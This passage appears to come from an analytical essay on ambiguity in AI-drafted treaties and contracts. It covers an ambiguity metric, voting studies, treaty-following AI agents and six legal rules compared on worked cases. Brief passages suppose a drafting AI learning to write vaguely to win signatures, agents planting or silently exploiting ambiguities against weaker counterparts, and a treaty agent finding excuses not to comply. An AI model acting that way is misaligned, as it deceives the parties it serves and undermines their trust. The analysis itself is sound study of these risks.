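So x is 1 if the rater thinks the text permits the case, 0 if the rater thinks the text prohibits it, and 0.5 if the rater answers no to both questions. If m is the average of x over all raters, disagreement about the case is

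d = 4m(1 − m)

This is 0 when every rater is sure of the same answer and 1 when they split evenly. The DELTA score is the average of d over all the cases.

Suppose a treaty requires each of two neighbouring states to give "30 days' notice" of military exercises, without specifying whether these are calendar or working days. Four raters judge three exercises.

| Exercise | The four raters' judgments (x) | Average (m) | Disagreement (d) |
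|---|---|---|---|
| Announced 20 days ahead | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announced 35 days ahead | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Announced 50 days ahead, then doubled in size a week before it starts | 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The clause scores (0 + 1 + 0.75) / 3, or about 0.58. If the wording were "30 calendar days", all four raters would accept the exercise announced 35 days ahead, and the score would fall to 0.25. The remaining 0.25 arises because the treaty doesn't cover exercises that grow after the announcement. DELTA counts gaps like this one as ambiguity, along with vagueness and double meanings.

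The score also depends heavily on the choice of cases. If the list included only exercises announced 20 and 60 days ahead, the same clause would score 0. Dong and colleagues therefore use DELTA only to compare texts tested on the same cases by the same raters.

Polling people about dozens of cases is expensive, so Dong and colleagues also built a version that uses language models. GPT-5 generates difficult cases by searching for situations that one text would allow and a rival text would forbid. It also generates pairs of opposed raters, such as a university administrator and a student activist. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, writes a paragraph about each rater's values and then answers as that person.

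To check this version against real people, the researchers wrote 20 university speech policies, ranging from precise bans on threats to "The university affirms its commitment to truth," and took 20 cases from real campus controversies. Thirty Americans, split equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents, rated each policy. The simulated raters' ranking of the policies had a correlation of 0.48 with the human ranking, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. This correlation is moderate and comes from one subject in one country. Diplomats from two hostile governments may be harder to simulate than American survey participants.

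Dong and colleagues also tested policies that sounded vague but divided nobody, and policies that sounded precise but used terms the two camps understood differently. They modelled these on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. DELTA ranked the ten policies that divided nobody as the ten least ambiguous. A model that rated each policy's ambiguity directly produced almost the reverse ranking. The researchers designed this test to make direct ratings fail, so it doesn't show how often they fail in practice. It does show why a treaty check should use concrete cases, since a clause can look exact to an outsider and still divide the two governments.

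### Whether ambiguous wording wins wider support

The case for constructive ambiguity is that more people can accept a text if they can read it in different ways. Dong and colleagues looked for this effect on Pol.is, a website where people post short proposals and vote on each other's. The software sorts voters into two groups with different voting patterns. The researchers measured a proposal's cross-group support as its approval rate in the group that liked it less, so a proposal with 90% approval in one group and 20% in the other scores 20%.

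More ambiguous proposals did not reliably win more cross-group support in any of the four discussions studied, one about regulating Uber in Taiwan and three about Austrian climate policy (energy, housing, and production and consumption). In the energy discussion, they tended to win slightly less.

The second test used AI-written statements from a 2023 experiment with the Habermas Machine. Small groups in Britain wrote their views on questions such as whether to raise the minimum wage. The system drafted four statements for each group, the members ranked and criticised them, and the system revised them. Dong and colleagues scored these statements for ambiguity and looked at groups whose members had started on both sides of the question.

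Fewer people strongly agreed with the more ambiguous statements. More people agreed slightly or were neutral, while the share who disagreed hardly changed.

These results are correlations, and the simulated raters who scored the texts were not checked against human raters on these subjects. Statement length or tone could explain some of the pattern. But the two kinds of data are consistent, which is a fair reason to doubt that vague wording helps members of the public agree.

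Voting results from Pol.is are much less informative about governments. Someone voting on Pol.is compares a vague proposal with clearer ones and loses nothing by rejecting it, while a negotiator often has to choose between an ambiguous clause and no treaty at all. A government can also block a deal, unlike a single voter, so moving from strong opposition to grudging acceptance matters far more in a treaty than in a poll. Diplomats also choose ambiguous words so that each side can point to a particular reading it likes, whereas a vague proposal on Pol.is may offer nobody anything definite.

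Dong and colleagues accept that ambiguity may still help with "elite bargaining". Their results could matter more when a treaty needs public approval, but the historical evidence is mixed even then. In 1998, 71% of voters in Northern Ireland approved the Good Friday Agreement despite its unclear terms on disarmament. A better test would give pairs of experienced negotiators the same dispute and a deadline, let only some pairs use ambiguous wording, and see which pairs reach a deal and whether it survives later disputes.

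### What an AI drafter might do to deliberate ambiguity

An AI system might take deliberate ambiguity for a mistake and remove it. Suppose the two neighbours settled on "30 days" because one insisted on calendar days and the other on working days. A system that tidied the text by adding "calendar" could lose them the treaty. He and colleagues' experiment shows that even a small model can make rules much less open to disagreement, but the researchers had asked it to. There seems to be no documented case of an AI system removing deliberate ambiguity from a compromise in real talks.

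Negotiators would probably notice a new word in a clause they had fought over for weeks, but they might miss a summary or translation that leaves out one of the clause's possible readings. This is the ambiguity collapse that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe. The treaty would still be ambiguous, but a minister who approved it from the summary might not know that.

AI could also expose an ambiguity to the other side. A delegation could run a draft through a tool like DELTA, with simulated raters for both governments, and see which cases the raters disagree on. The 0.48 correlation suggests that this would sometimes work, though nobody seems to have reported trying it in live talks. It would help a government whose counterpart hoped it would overlook a second meaning. If both governments already knew about the two readings, as the Security Council did in 1967, they would learn nothing new from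 the tool.

Exposing an ambiguity in an agreement is more likely to do damage in domestic politics than in relations between the states. Leaders of two states sometimes describe the same clause differently to their publics, and opposition parties could use AI to find the ambiguity on the day the text is published. Journalists and lawyers have always been able to find such ambiguities, but AI makes the work faster and cheaper.

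The AI might also introduce an ambiguity that neither side chose. This is the easiest case to miss because nobody is looking for it. The Habermas Machine generated the wording of its statements, which varied in ambiguity. But DELTA scores are only relative, so they don't show that it writes more ambiguously than a human mediator would.

How vaguely an AI system drafts depends largely on what its developer rewards. Training a system on people's approval would do little to make it vaguer if people agree less strongly with vague statements, as they did in the British groups. A system rewarded only when two governments sign could learn to write vaguely, because a clause with two meanings may be the quickest way to get both signatures. The governments might then discover years later that they had never agreed, and the negotiating record would not help, since neither had discussed the point.

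### Agents that refuse to breach a treaty

States may also use AI agents to carry out treaties after signing them. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes agents that generally obey the state that deploys them but refuse any action that would violate a chosen treaty. The article focuses on future treaties about advanced AI, although the same design could work for trade or arms control. The article does not cover the use of AI to write treaties.

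The aim of building AI agents that cannot knowingly breach a treaty is to make promises between states more believable. A government that deploys thousands of loyal agents may struggle to convince its neighbours that none of them will break a treaty when that would be useful. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press, while an agent built only for loyalty might do neither. With agents that could not knowingly breach the treaty, other states would need fewer intrusive inspections.

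One possible design has the agent reason through several steps before it acts:

1. It checks whether its goal or plan might conflict with the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant clause and works out the plausible readings.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other sources, such as rulings by a body the treaty has set up, and ranks the readings.
4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach, and compares that with a level of legal risk that the treaty or the body has accepted.
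5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and can suggest an alternative.

Suppose a treaty requires 30 days' notice of military exercises, and an army tells an AI agent to schedule one 35 days after announcing it. The exercise is lawful if "30 days" means calendar days and a breach if it means working days. A diplomat could leave the question open, but the agent has to either schedule the exercise or refuse.

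The accepted level of risk then works like a default rule. Suppose the agent puts the chance that the treaty means working days at 30%. If the treaty allows a 10% risk of breach, the agent refuses and the army has to wait. If the treaty allows a 40% risk, the exercise goes ahead and the neighbour may get less warning than it is entitled to. States that negotiate this percentage are deciding who bears the risk for every unclear clause in the treaty, perhaps without realising it. They would also be relying on the agent's estimate, which may change when someone rewords the question.

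### Who decides what the treaty means

An agent could look for the best reading, as a neutral judge would, or for any defensible reading that suits its own government, as a government lawyer might. *Treaty-Following AI* considers it unlikely that states would deploy agents that ignored their interests entirely. If that is right, each neighbour's agent would probably count calendar days for its own exercises, while its government complained that the other side owed it working days. States might tolerate such small differences, but not on a clause that matters to them.

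States could reduce ambiguity by writing longer treaties. AI agents can read far more text than officials can, so a treaty could cover individual military bases and many possible disputes. But more text can also contain more ambiguities and contradictions, and length doesn't help if a clause is unclear because the governments disagree.

The article's main answer to the remaining ambiguity is that the states should agree on special rules of interpretation and set up a human tribunal or arbitral body with the final say. The Vienna Convention lets states give their terms a special meaning. The tribunal could rule on disputes as they arise and on hypothetical cases in advance, and the agents would follow its rulings or predict what it would decide. In the example, someone could ask the tribunal about an exercise announced 35 days ahead, before any army had planned such an exercise.

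This is a sensible answer for accidental ambiguity, and it also protects against a form of cheating. Treaty law considers how states have applied a treaty, so a government could publish many false records online that support its own reading and hope that the agents learn from them. To guard against this, the states could limit the agents to the tribunal's rulings and an authenticated set of records.

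A tribunal works less well for deliberate ambiguity, because it would have to make the choice that the governments avoided. The governments would then fight over who sits on it, since the choice of interpreter would matter as much as it did in the Rambouillet draft on Kosovo. The article accepts that states might leave the treaty if the tribunal moved too far from what they intended.

States could instead list the clauses they have left open on purpose and require their agents to refer any action under those clauses to officials on both sides. That would preserve the compromise, but the agents would no longer enforce the treaty automatically on the points where the states trust each other least. The states would also have to write down which clauses they disagree about, which would be too politically damaging for some leaders to do in public.

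The use of AI agents designed to follow treaties is still a proposal. *Treaty-Following AI* describes the agents available when it appeared as too unreliable, although AI-written briefs entered anonymously in a leading international law competition in 2025 earned average to superior scores. At least two obstacles would remain even if the agents got better at legal reasoning. States would still need a way to verify that their rivals' agents follow the treaty, and an agent that excels at legal reasoning may be better at finding a defensible excuse for not following it.

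## Rules for AI-drafted texts compared on five cases

Lawmakers could keep the existing rules on ambiguity, write new ones for AI-drafted texts, or let the parties choose their own. Six possible rules give quite different results in the same five cases.

Assume in each case that both readings are reasonable and that the evidence of meaning is evenly balanced.

- **Chair:** A retailer's AI system writes consumer terms that allow returns "within 30 days" for a full refund. A customer receives a €400 chair ten days after ordering it and returns it on day 35. The retailer counts from the order and the customer counts from the delivery.
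- **Delivery:** Two firms' agents negotiate a sale with delivery "within 30 days", a phrase the supplier's agent proposed. The goods arrive on day 40, and €20,000 depends on whether the phrase means calendar days or working days.
- **Coffee machines:** A small café's agent drafts a one-year contract under which a large supplier will service the café's machines "bimonthly", which can mean twice a month or every two months. The supplier's agent notices both meanings and accepts without asking. The café expected 24 visits and gets six. At €100 a visit, the missing 18 are worth €1,800.
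- **Fine:** An AI-drafted regulation sets a fine of $1,000 "for each violation". A carrier misses one monthly report on the brakes of 40 trailers and owes either $1,000 or $40,000.
- **Treaty:** Two neighbouring states disagree about whether to require 30 calendar days' or 30 working days' notice of military exercises. A mediator's AI tool suggests "30 days", and both states sign a minute recording that they have left the kind of day open. One of them then announces an exercise 35 days ahead, and the other objects.

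### Six possible rules

1. **User as drafter.** Courts keep present law and treat the words an AI system writes as words its user supplied. In a contract, they read those words against the user only if the other evidence fails to settle the meaning.
2. **Strict reading.** If the other side could not negotiate an AI-written text, the court adopts the reading that hurts the user as soon as it finds two reasonable readings.
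3. **Neutral rule.** If both sides' agents wrote the text, the court ignores who supplied the words. It rules against the party claiming the benefit of the duty, as French law does for negotiated contracts, or against the party with the burden of proof.
4. **Cheapest to ask.** The loss falls on the party that could have noticed the ambiguity and asked about it at the lowest cost.
5. **Agreed method.** The court applies whatever method of resolving ambiguity the parties agreed on before the dispute, such as a named arbitrator or AI model.
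6. **Recorded ambiguity.** If both sides recorded before signing that they were leaving a particular point open, the court treats that point as not agreed. It does not penalise the drafter, and a party whose claim depends on the point loses that claim.

The table shows the results. "Not covered" means that present law still applies, with the result in the first row.

| Rule | Chair | Delivery | Coffee machines | Fine | Treaty |
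|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User as drafter | Retailer refunds €400 | Supplier pays €20,000 | Café goes without 18 visits, unless it proves that the supplier knew what it meant | Unsettled | Neither state is the drafter, so a court has to choose a reading |
| Strict reading | Retailer refunds €400 | Not covered | Not covered | $1,000, if the rule extends to agencies | Not covered |
| Neutral rule | Not covered | Supplier pays nothing | Not covered | Not covered | Objecting state loses, if the rule extends to a mediator's text |
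| Cheapest to ask | Retailer refunds €400 | No clear loser if both firms have similar tools | Supplier owes all 24 visits | $1,000 | No answer, because both states knew |
| Agreed method | Depends on the method in the retailer's form | Depends on the method | Depends on the method | Not covered | The tribunal named in the treaty decides |
| Recorded ambiguity | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Neither reading prevails, so the objection fails |

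The customer gets the refund under every rule except possibly the agreed method, because the retailer could write a method into its form that favours its own reading. The strict reading makes a difference only if the retailer has good outside evidence, such as that a shop assistant told the customer the 30 days ran from the order.

The results differ most in the two business deals. In the delivery case, the supplier pays €20,000 or nothing, depending on whether the court considers who proposed the phrase. The café reliably gets its visits only under the cheapest-to-ask rule. The neutral rule would not help the café even if it applied, because the café is claiming the benefit of the supplier's duty.

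Three of the rules can't deal with the fine, because the carrier had no part in writing the regulation. Officials might have recorded that they were leaving "each violation" open, but the carrier never agreed to that. Lenity or something like it is therefore still needed, however good the rules for contracts are.

In the treaty case, the objection fails under both the neutral rule and the recorded-ambiguity rule, but the results would differ if the state planning the exercise asked a tribunal to declare that 35 days was enough. The tribunal would grant the declaration under the French version of the neutral rule, which always favours the state that owes notice. Under the recorded-ambiguity rule, it would refuse because neither state had agreed to calendar days, a result closer to what the two governments signed.

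### Where the rules come from

Treating the user as the drafter requires no new law. Trans-Lex's version of contra proferentem for international trade applies where "doubts remain" after a court has interpreted the term, and its wording does not require a human author. Gervais and Nay argue more generally that attributing an AI system's acts to its user serves the practical purposes for which others want to give AI systems legal personality.

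Zhai also thinks existing contract law is flexible enough, but some lawyers are less confident. The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* summarises a 2026 paper by Hoffman and Bridget McCormack, the association's president. They expect courts to fall back on doctrines that nobody designed for AI agents, with costly and unpredictable results. Arbel and Hoffman go further and argue that contra proferentem, like the search for intent, assumes there is a human whose mental state the court is trying to find.

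That is a serious problem for the search for intent but a smaller one for contra proferentem. The tie-breaking version applies only after the search for intent has failed, so it works even if no one meant anything by the words. It does need someone who can respond to the threat of a loss, and a user can respond by changing its system or its instructions. Adding a single sentence to the instructions may be enough. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested extra instructions in negotiations between one agent acting for a caterer and another acting for its customer. One such instruction warned about default and advised considering contingency clauses.

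A court also has to find the user. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a register of AI agents, modelled partly on company registration, to help identify who is responsible and ensure that money is available for disputes. The register would help the café if it didn't know whose agent it had dealt with, but it wouldn't settle what "bimonthly" means.

No source seems to propose the strict reading specifically for AI-written text. The rule extends Horton's defence of reading standard forms against the firms that write them, but unlike Horton's proposal, it doesn't let a firm rebut the presumption.

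The neutral rule adapts existing French law and the ordinary burden of proof. In *Internationality Overreach in the Interpretation of Uniform Private Law Conventions*, Kryla-Cudna (2025) argues, against the common view, that contra proferentem does not apply to contracts under the CISG, the UN convention on international sales of goods. If Kryla-Cudna is right and the two firms in the delivery case are in different countries that use the convention, a court may already have to decide without the drafter test. According to Hoffman, courts' other tie-breakers are the burden of proof and, as a last resort, declaring that there was never a contract. That last resort would be awkward in the delivery case because the buyer already has the goods.

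The cheapest-to-ask rule combines the cost argument for contra proferentem with the duty of bidders in American procurement to ask about obvious ambiguities. The closest published proposal, by Vincent Ooi, concerns mistakes. According to Cheong and Zou's *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting* (2025), Ooi suggests that whoever deploys an algorithm should bear the risk that it fails, except where it would be unreasonable for the other side to exploit an obvious mistake.

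Two sources support the agreed method. Arbel and Hoffman propose clauses that name an AI model as interpreter, and Bayern (2016), in *Contract Meta-Interpretation*, argues that courts should interpret a contract by whichever method the parties preferred. The recorded-ambiguity rule takes its result from Ben-Shahar's proposal to favour the defendant when parties tried to settle a term and failed. It adds a signed record so that neither side can later claim that both had meant to leave the point open.

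### Unconscionability as a supplement

Rules that choose between two readings can't help a customer when both readings are harsh. They also don't deal well with a firm whose system produces thousands of unfair terms without any employee intending it. Cheong and Zou propose using unconscionability, the doctrine against grossly unfair deals, for such cases. They prefer the statutory versions because the traditional doctrine requires proof that the stronger party knew of the other's special disadvantage.

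Under section 21 of the Australian Consumer Law, a court can find a "system of conduct" unconscionable without identifying anyone it disadvantaged. In *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), an online college had removed two checks that protected students from misconduct by its course advisers and from enrolling in unsuitable courses. If students stayed enrolled past a certain date, the government paid the college their fees and the students owed the government. Australia's High Court inferred from the removal of the checks that the college intended to profit from the bad enrolments.

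That reasoning could help the café. Suppose the supplier had instructed its agent to ask about unclear terms that might cost the supplier money and to ignore those that might save it money. A court could infer from that instruction that the supplier meant to profit from its customers' poor drafting, even if nobody there had read the café's contract. The supplier would probably reply that declining to correct another firm's draft is ordinary bargaining, and the outcome is hard to predict.

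The supplier might also lose under the law of mistake. The majority's test in *Quoine*, the Singapore trading case, could be met if a manager read the agent's note about "bimonthly" and let the agent carry on in order to exploit the café's mistake. However, the majority distinguished a mistake about a contract term from a mistaken assumption behind the contract, so the café would have to show that its mistake was about the term itself.

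American courts often weigh unfair bargaining and unfair terms on a "sliding scale", under which strong evidence of one makes up for weak evidence of the other. In *Carboni v. Arrospide*, a California court considered a $99,000 loan at 200% interest, about ten times the standard rate. It thought the rate so extreme that it required only slight unfairness in the bargaining. Cheong and Zou would apply the same scale to terms generated by an opaque algorithm.

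The doctrine is a poor general rule for ambiguity. A court can use it to strike out an extortionate interest rate, but not to choose between 30 calendar days and 30 working days, since neither is extortionate.

### Whether AI makes every ambiguity obvious

The outcome under the cheapest-to-ask rule depends largely on what counts as noticing an ambiguity. If a €1 check can find nearly any double meaning, a court might decide that every ambiguity is now patent and that whoever failed to ask should lose.

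That would be a mistake, because these checks can produce a great many warnings. *RCBSF* (2026) describes an automated system for revising contracts. For very short texts, its prompt includes the instruction to "try to identify at least 8-15 potential risks/missing elements". Run separately on each of 20 short clauses, such a prompt would return 160 to 300 warnings. Finding the one that later mattered among them would prove little.

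A better test is whether the party treated the ambiguity as important. In the café case, the supplier's log might record that its agent compared the cost of 24 visits with that of six and priced the contract for six. That would be much stronger evidence than a line in a long list of warnings. If the log contained only a general warning that "bimonthly" was vague, the court would have reason to hesitate.

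A broad duty to ask would also hurt people without good tools. Suppose the café's owner had no AI system and the supplier's agent had written "bimonthly". If the court judged her by what a firm with current AI could have noticed, she might lose for missing something she had no practical way to check. If it judged each party by what it could have noticed with its own tools, she would be safe, but firms would gain by owning poor tools or leaving good ones switched off. A court could reduce that problem by looking at what a firm uses elsewhere in its business. For example, a supplier that uses capable AI to set its prices should not be able to claim that it reads contracts without any.

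In consumer contracts, the comparison of costs still goes against the retailer, even though it might argue that any customer could have pasted the returns policy into a free chatbot and discovered the ambiguity. If each check cost €1, 10,000 customers would spend €10,000 to do separately what the retailer could do once for €1. And a customer who found the ambiguity usually couldn't change the wording.

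It is hard to compare two firms' tools. In a tournament of automated negotiators, *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) found that sophistication alone did not guarantee good results. One system trained only on isolated negotiations reached far fewer deals once rival agents competed with it for scarce demand. The same design, trained against rivals, avoided that failure but performed badly because the data it received in use did not match its training data. The tournament tested bargaining, which is a different skill from reading a contract, but the results are still a reason for courts to give more weight to what an agent did in the deal than to how advanced it was supposed to be.

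The cheapest-to-ask rule needs a fallback when there is little evidence about the tools or when asking would have been about equally easy for both sides. In the delivery case, both agents could have asked "Which days?" with almost no effort. The court could then apply the neutral rule or stay with the user-as-drafter rule, which would bring back the argument about who supplied the words.

### Agreed methods and machine-readable terms

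The agreed method works best when the parties choose one they can use both before and after signing. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes having software do part of this work, mainly for agreements that software can enforce automatically. Its example is a contract for a trip with a flight and a hotel. If the contract doesn't require the dates and destinations to match, an agent could book a flight to one city and a hotel in another and still comply.

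To catch such problems, the paper suggests "formalizer agents" that turn the parties' intentions into precise clauses, explain them in ordinary language, and search for outcomes that comply with the clauses but that nobody wanted. For the delivery contract, a formalizer could ask both firms whether a shipment arriving on day 40 would be late. A busy manager can judge a concrete example like this more easily than a warning that a clause is ambiguous.

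Another scheme is meant to preserve the terms themselves. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, from June 2026, describes an open standard that lets an agent find the terms of a deal before it pays. Software computes a short fingerprint from the exact text and records it with the payment. Each side keeps a copy of the terms, and if anyone later changes a word in a copy, that copy no longer matches the fingerprint.

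This would prevent many arguments about which version of a contract applied. It wouldn't settle the delivery case, where both firms accept that the contract says "within 30 days". In the association's podcast episode *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, McCormack separates the problem of finding and preserving terms from problems with the AI itself, such as an agent that claims authority it doesn't have.

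The protocol also lets the parties choose the governing law and how to resolve disputes, and that choice may allocate more risk than it appears to. If the supplier's agent proposed "30 days", the supplier pays €20,000 under California law but nothing under the French rule for negotiated contracts. An agent that fills in the governing law as a routine detail could therefore decide which party bears the loss before anyone notices an ambiguity.

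An agreed method of interpretation can itself be unclear. Bayern would have courts consider all evidence of which method the parties preferred, even if they preferred one limited to the text. If the parties had no preference, courts would use the method reasonable parties in the same position would have wanted. This fallback matters for AI agents because two of them may accept a standard interpretation clause that neither user has seen.

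Bayern also treats contra proferentem as a possible exception to the parties' freedom to choose a method. Consumer terms need this exception, because otherwise the retailer could name a method that always counts from the order date and undo the protection that every other rule gives the customer.

### What each rule would encourage

Each rule gives people some reason to behave badly, and AI agents may find these opportunities faster than human negotiators did.

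**Planting ambiguity.** The neutral rule is the most vulnerable to planted ambiguity, because the party that owes a duty gains from vague wording. Suppose a buyer will pay €500 extra for delivery in calendar days. The supplier's agent writes "30 days", charges the extra €500 and delivers within 30 working days. If the buyer's agent doesn't notice the double meaning, the supplier keeps the money and owes no late fee. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of agents that find a flaw in the other side's agent and build a strategy around it, and notes that the stronger agent is better able to do so.

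The neutral rule therefore suits firms with similarly capable agents. Its compensating advantage is that each side knows in advance which clauses to check. The buyer has to read the delivery clause closely and the supplier the payment clause, whoever wrote them.

The user-as-drafter rule discourages drafters from planting ambiguity but leaves the other side free to exploit an accidental one, as the coffee supplier does. The cheapest-to-ask rule discourages both, because someone who planted an ambiguity knew about it. Under the recorded-ambiguity rule, drafters might add a standard sentence saying that both parties deliberately left every unclear term open. Courts should ignore such sentences and require a record that names the particular point and the readings in dispute.

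**Making the other side write.** If the drafter bears the loss, a firm can tell its agent never to propose wording and to ask the other side for it. If both agents had that instruction, neither would propose any. A firm that waits for the other side's draft to avoid a small risk of ambiguity may also end up with a worse price. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that opening offers heavily influenced the final deals between AI agents, more than each side's actual valuations did.

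The neutral rule removes this incentive completely. The cheapest-to-ask rule also does so in principle, because under it, asking a question matters more than having written the clause.

**Keeping or deleting records.** The user-as-drafter rule requires records of who proposed each phrase, and both firms normally have copies of the messages. The cheapest-to-ask rule requires records of what each agent noticed, and only one firm might have those. The coffee supplier would have a strong reason to delete its log, or to set its agent not to keep one. If a firm deleted records it would normally keep, a court could presume that the firm had noticed the ambiguity. If firms extended fingerprints like those in the Legal Context Protocol to drafts and logs, they could prove that they hadn't altered these records.

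A signed record that an ambiguity was deliberate would save some of this effort. Without one, a court may have to search the drafts for signs of a failed negotiation, and the rules that limit the use of earlier negotiations to interpret a written contract could hinder that search. For governments, though, signing such a record may be too politically damaging.

**Writing too much.** Any rule that punishes unclear wording encourages longer texts, and AI makes them easier to write. AEI reports that the economists Roberto Corrao, Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry found that even tiny costs of writing extra detail can make it sensible to leave a contract imprecise. If AI removes most of those costs, contracts should become more complete.

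But each new clause can also conflict with the others. A contract with 20 clauses has 190 pairs of clauses that might contradict each other, while one with 200 has 19,900. An agent can check them all, but a café owner can't. The strict reading would probably add the most length, because a firm that can't rely on outside evidence has to put everything in the form.

Placing the risk on the party that could most easily have asked would encourage too many questions. A firm could send 300 automatic queries before every contract and later claim that it had asked about everything. Courts should therefore count a question only if it identifies the two readings and is specific enough for the other side to answer. The coffee supplier could have met that standard by asking, "Do you mean twice a month or every two months?"

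### The objection to a special rule for AI text

A rule that applies only to AI-written text would treat identical sentences differently. Suppose two retailers have identically worded returns policies, one written by a lawyer and the other by an AI system. Under the strict reading as stated, only the second retailer would be unable to use evidence of what its customers had been told. Both retailers' customers have the same problem and probably don't know or care who wrote the terms.

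The rule would also be hard to apply. Lawyers accept some AI suggestions and reject others, so a clause might contain three words from a model and forty from a person. Firms could avoid the rule by having an employee retype the text. Once AI helps write nearly every contract, a special rule for AI text would become the general rule without anyone having decided that it should.

UNCITRAL's Model Law stops courts from refusing to enforce a contract merely because it was automated. This principle concerns validity, so it doesn't forbid a different rule of interpretation for automated contracts. But it reflects a sensible view that automation alone is a poor reason to treat people differently.

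Supporters of a special rule can reply that when the parties' tools differ, treating their texts alike leaves the party with the weaker tool at a disadvantage. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) simulated consumer markets in which agents negotiated with each other, and found that users with weaker agents lost significant amounts of money to users with stronger ones. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that some leading models consistently beat weaker ones in negotiation games. Anthropic's marketplace experiment suggested that people may not know they need protection.

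The advantage isn't automatic. When Cosentino and colleagues gave agents information about what the other side wanted, the agents understood it well but did not reliably get better deals. All these experiments measured prices and other bargaining results, so they provide little direct evidence about who notices an ambiguous clause. They do support the narrower point that a user's choice of AI system can affect the outcome without either side realising it.

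The reply is therefore a good argument for considering whether the parties had unequal tools, but a weaker one for a rule based on AI authorship. A large supplier with fifty lawyers has much the same advantage over a café as one with an excellent AI agent. The law already considers such differences when it protects consumers who can't negotiate, or interprets a treaty the way a tribe that didn't know English would have understood it.

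Most of the six rules can do the same without mentioning AI. The strict reading could cover any text that the other side had no chance to negotiate, and the neutral rule any text that both sides helped to write. This would bring in some business contracts that look automated but are really standard forms. In McCormack's example, a manufacturer's purchasing agent is misconfigured and accepts suppliers' terms with a broad indemnity clause in 12,000 deals over one weekend. If that clause were ambiguous, the strict reading would favour the manufacturer only if its agent had no chance to change the terms, not if the agent could have negotiated but had the wrong settings.

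Rules worded this way can also adapt without being amended. If cafés come to have agents as good as their suppliers', the cheapest-to-ask rule will stop favouring them. But courts would need evidence about each side's tools and chances to negotiate, which could cost more than the €1,800 at stake in the coffee contract. For small disputes, a presumption that the larger firm could more easily have asked might be accurate enough.
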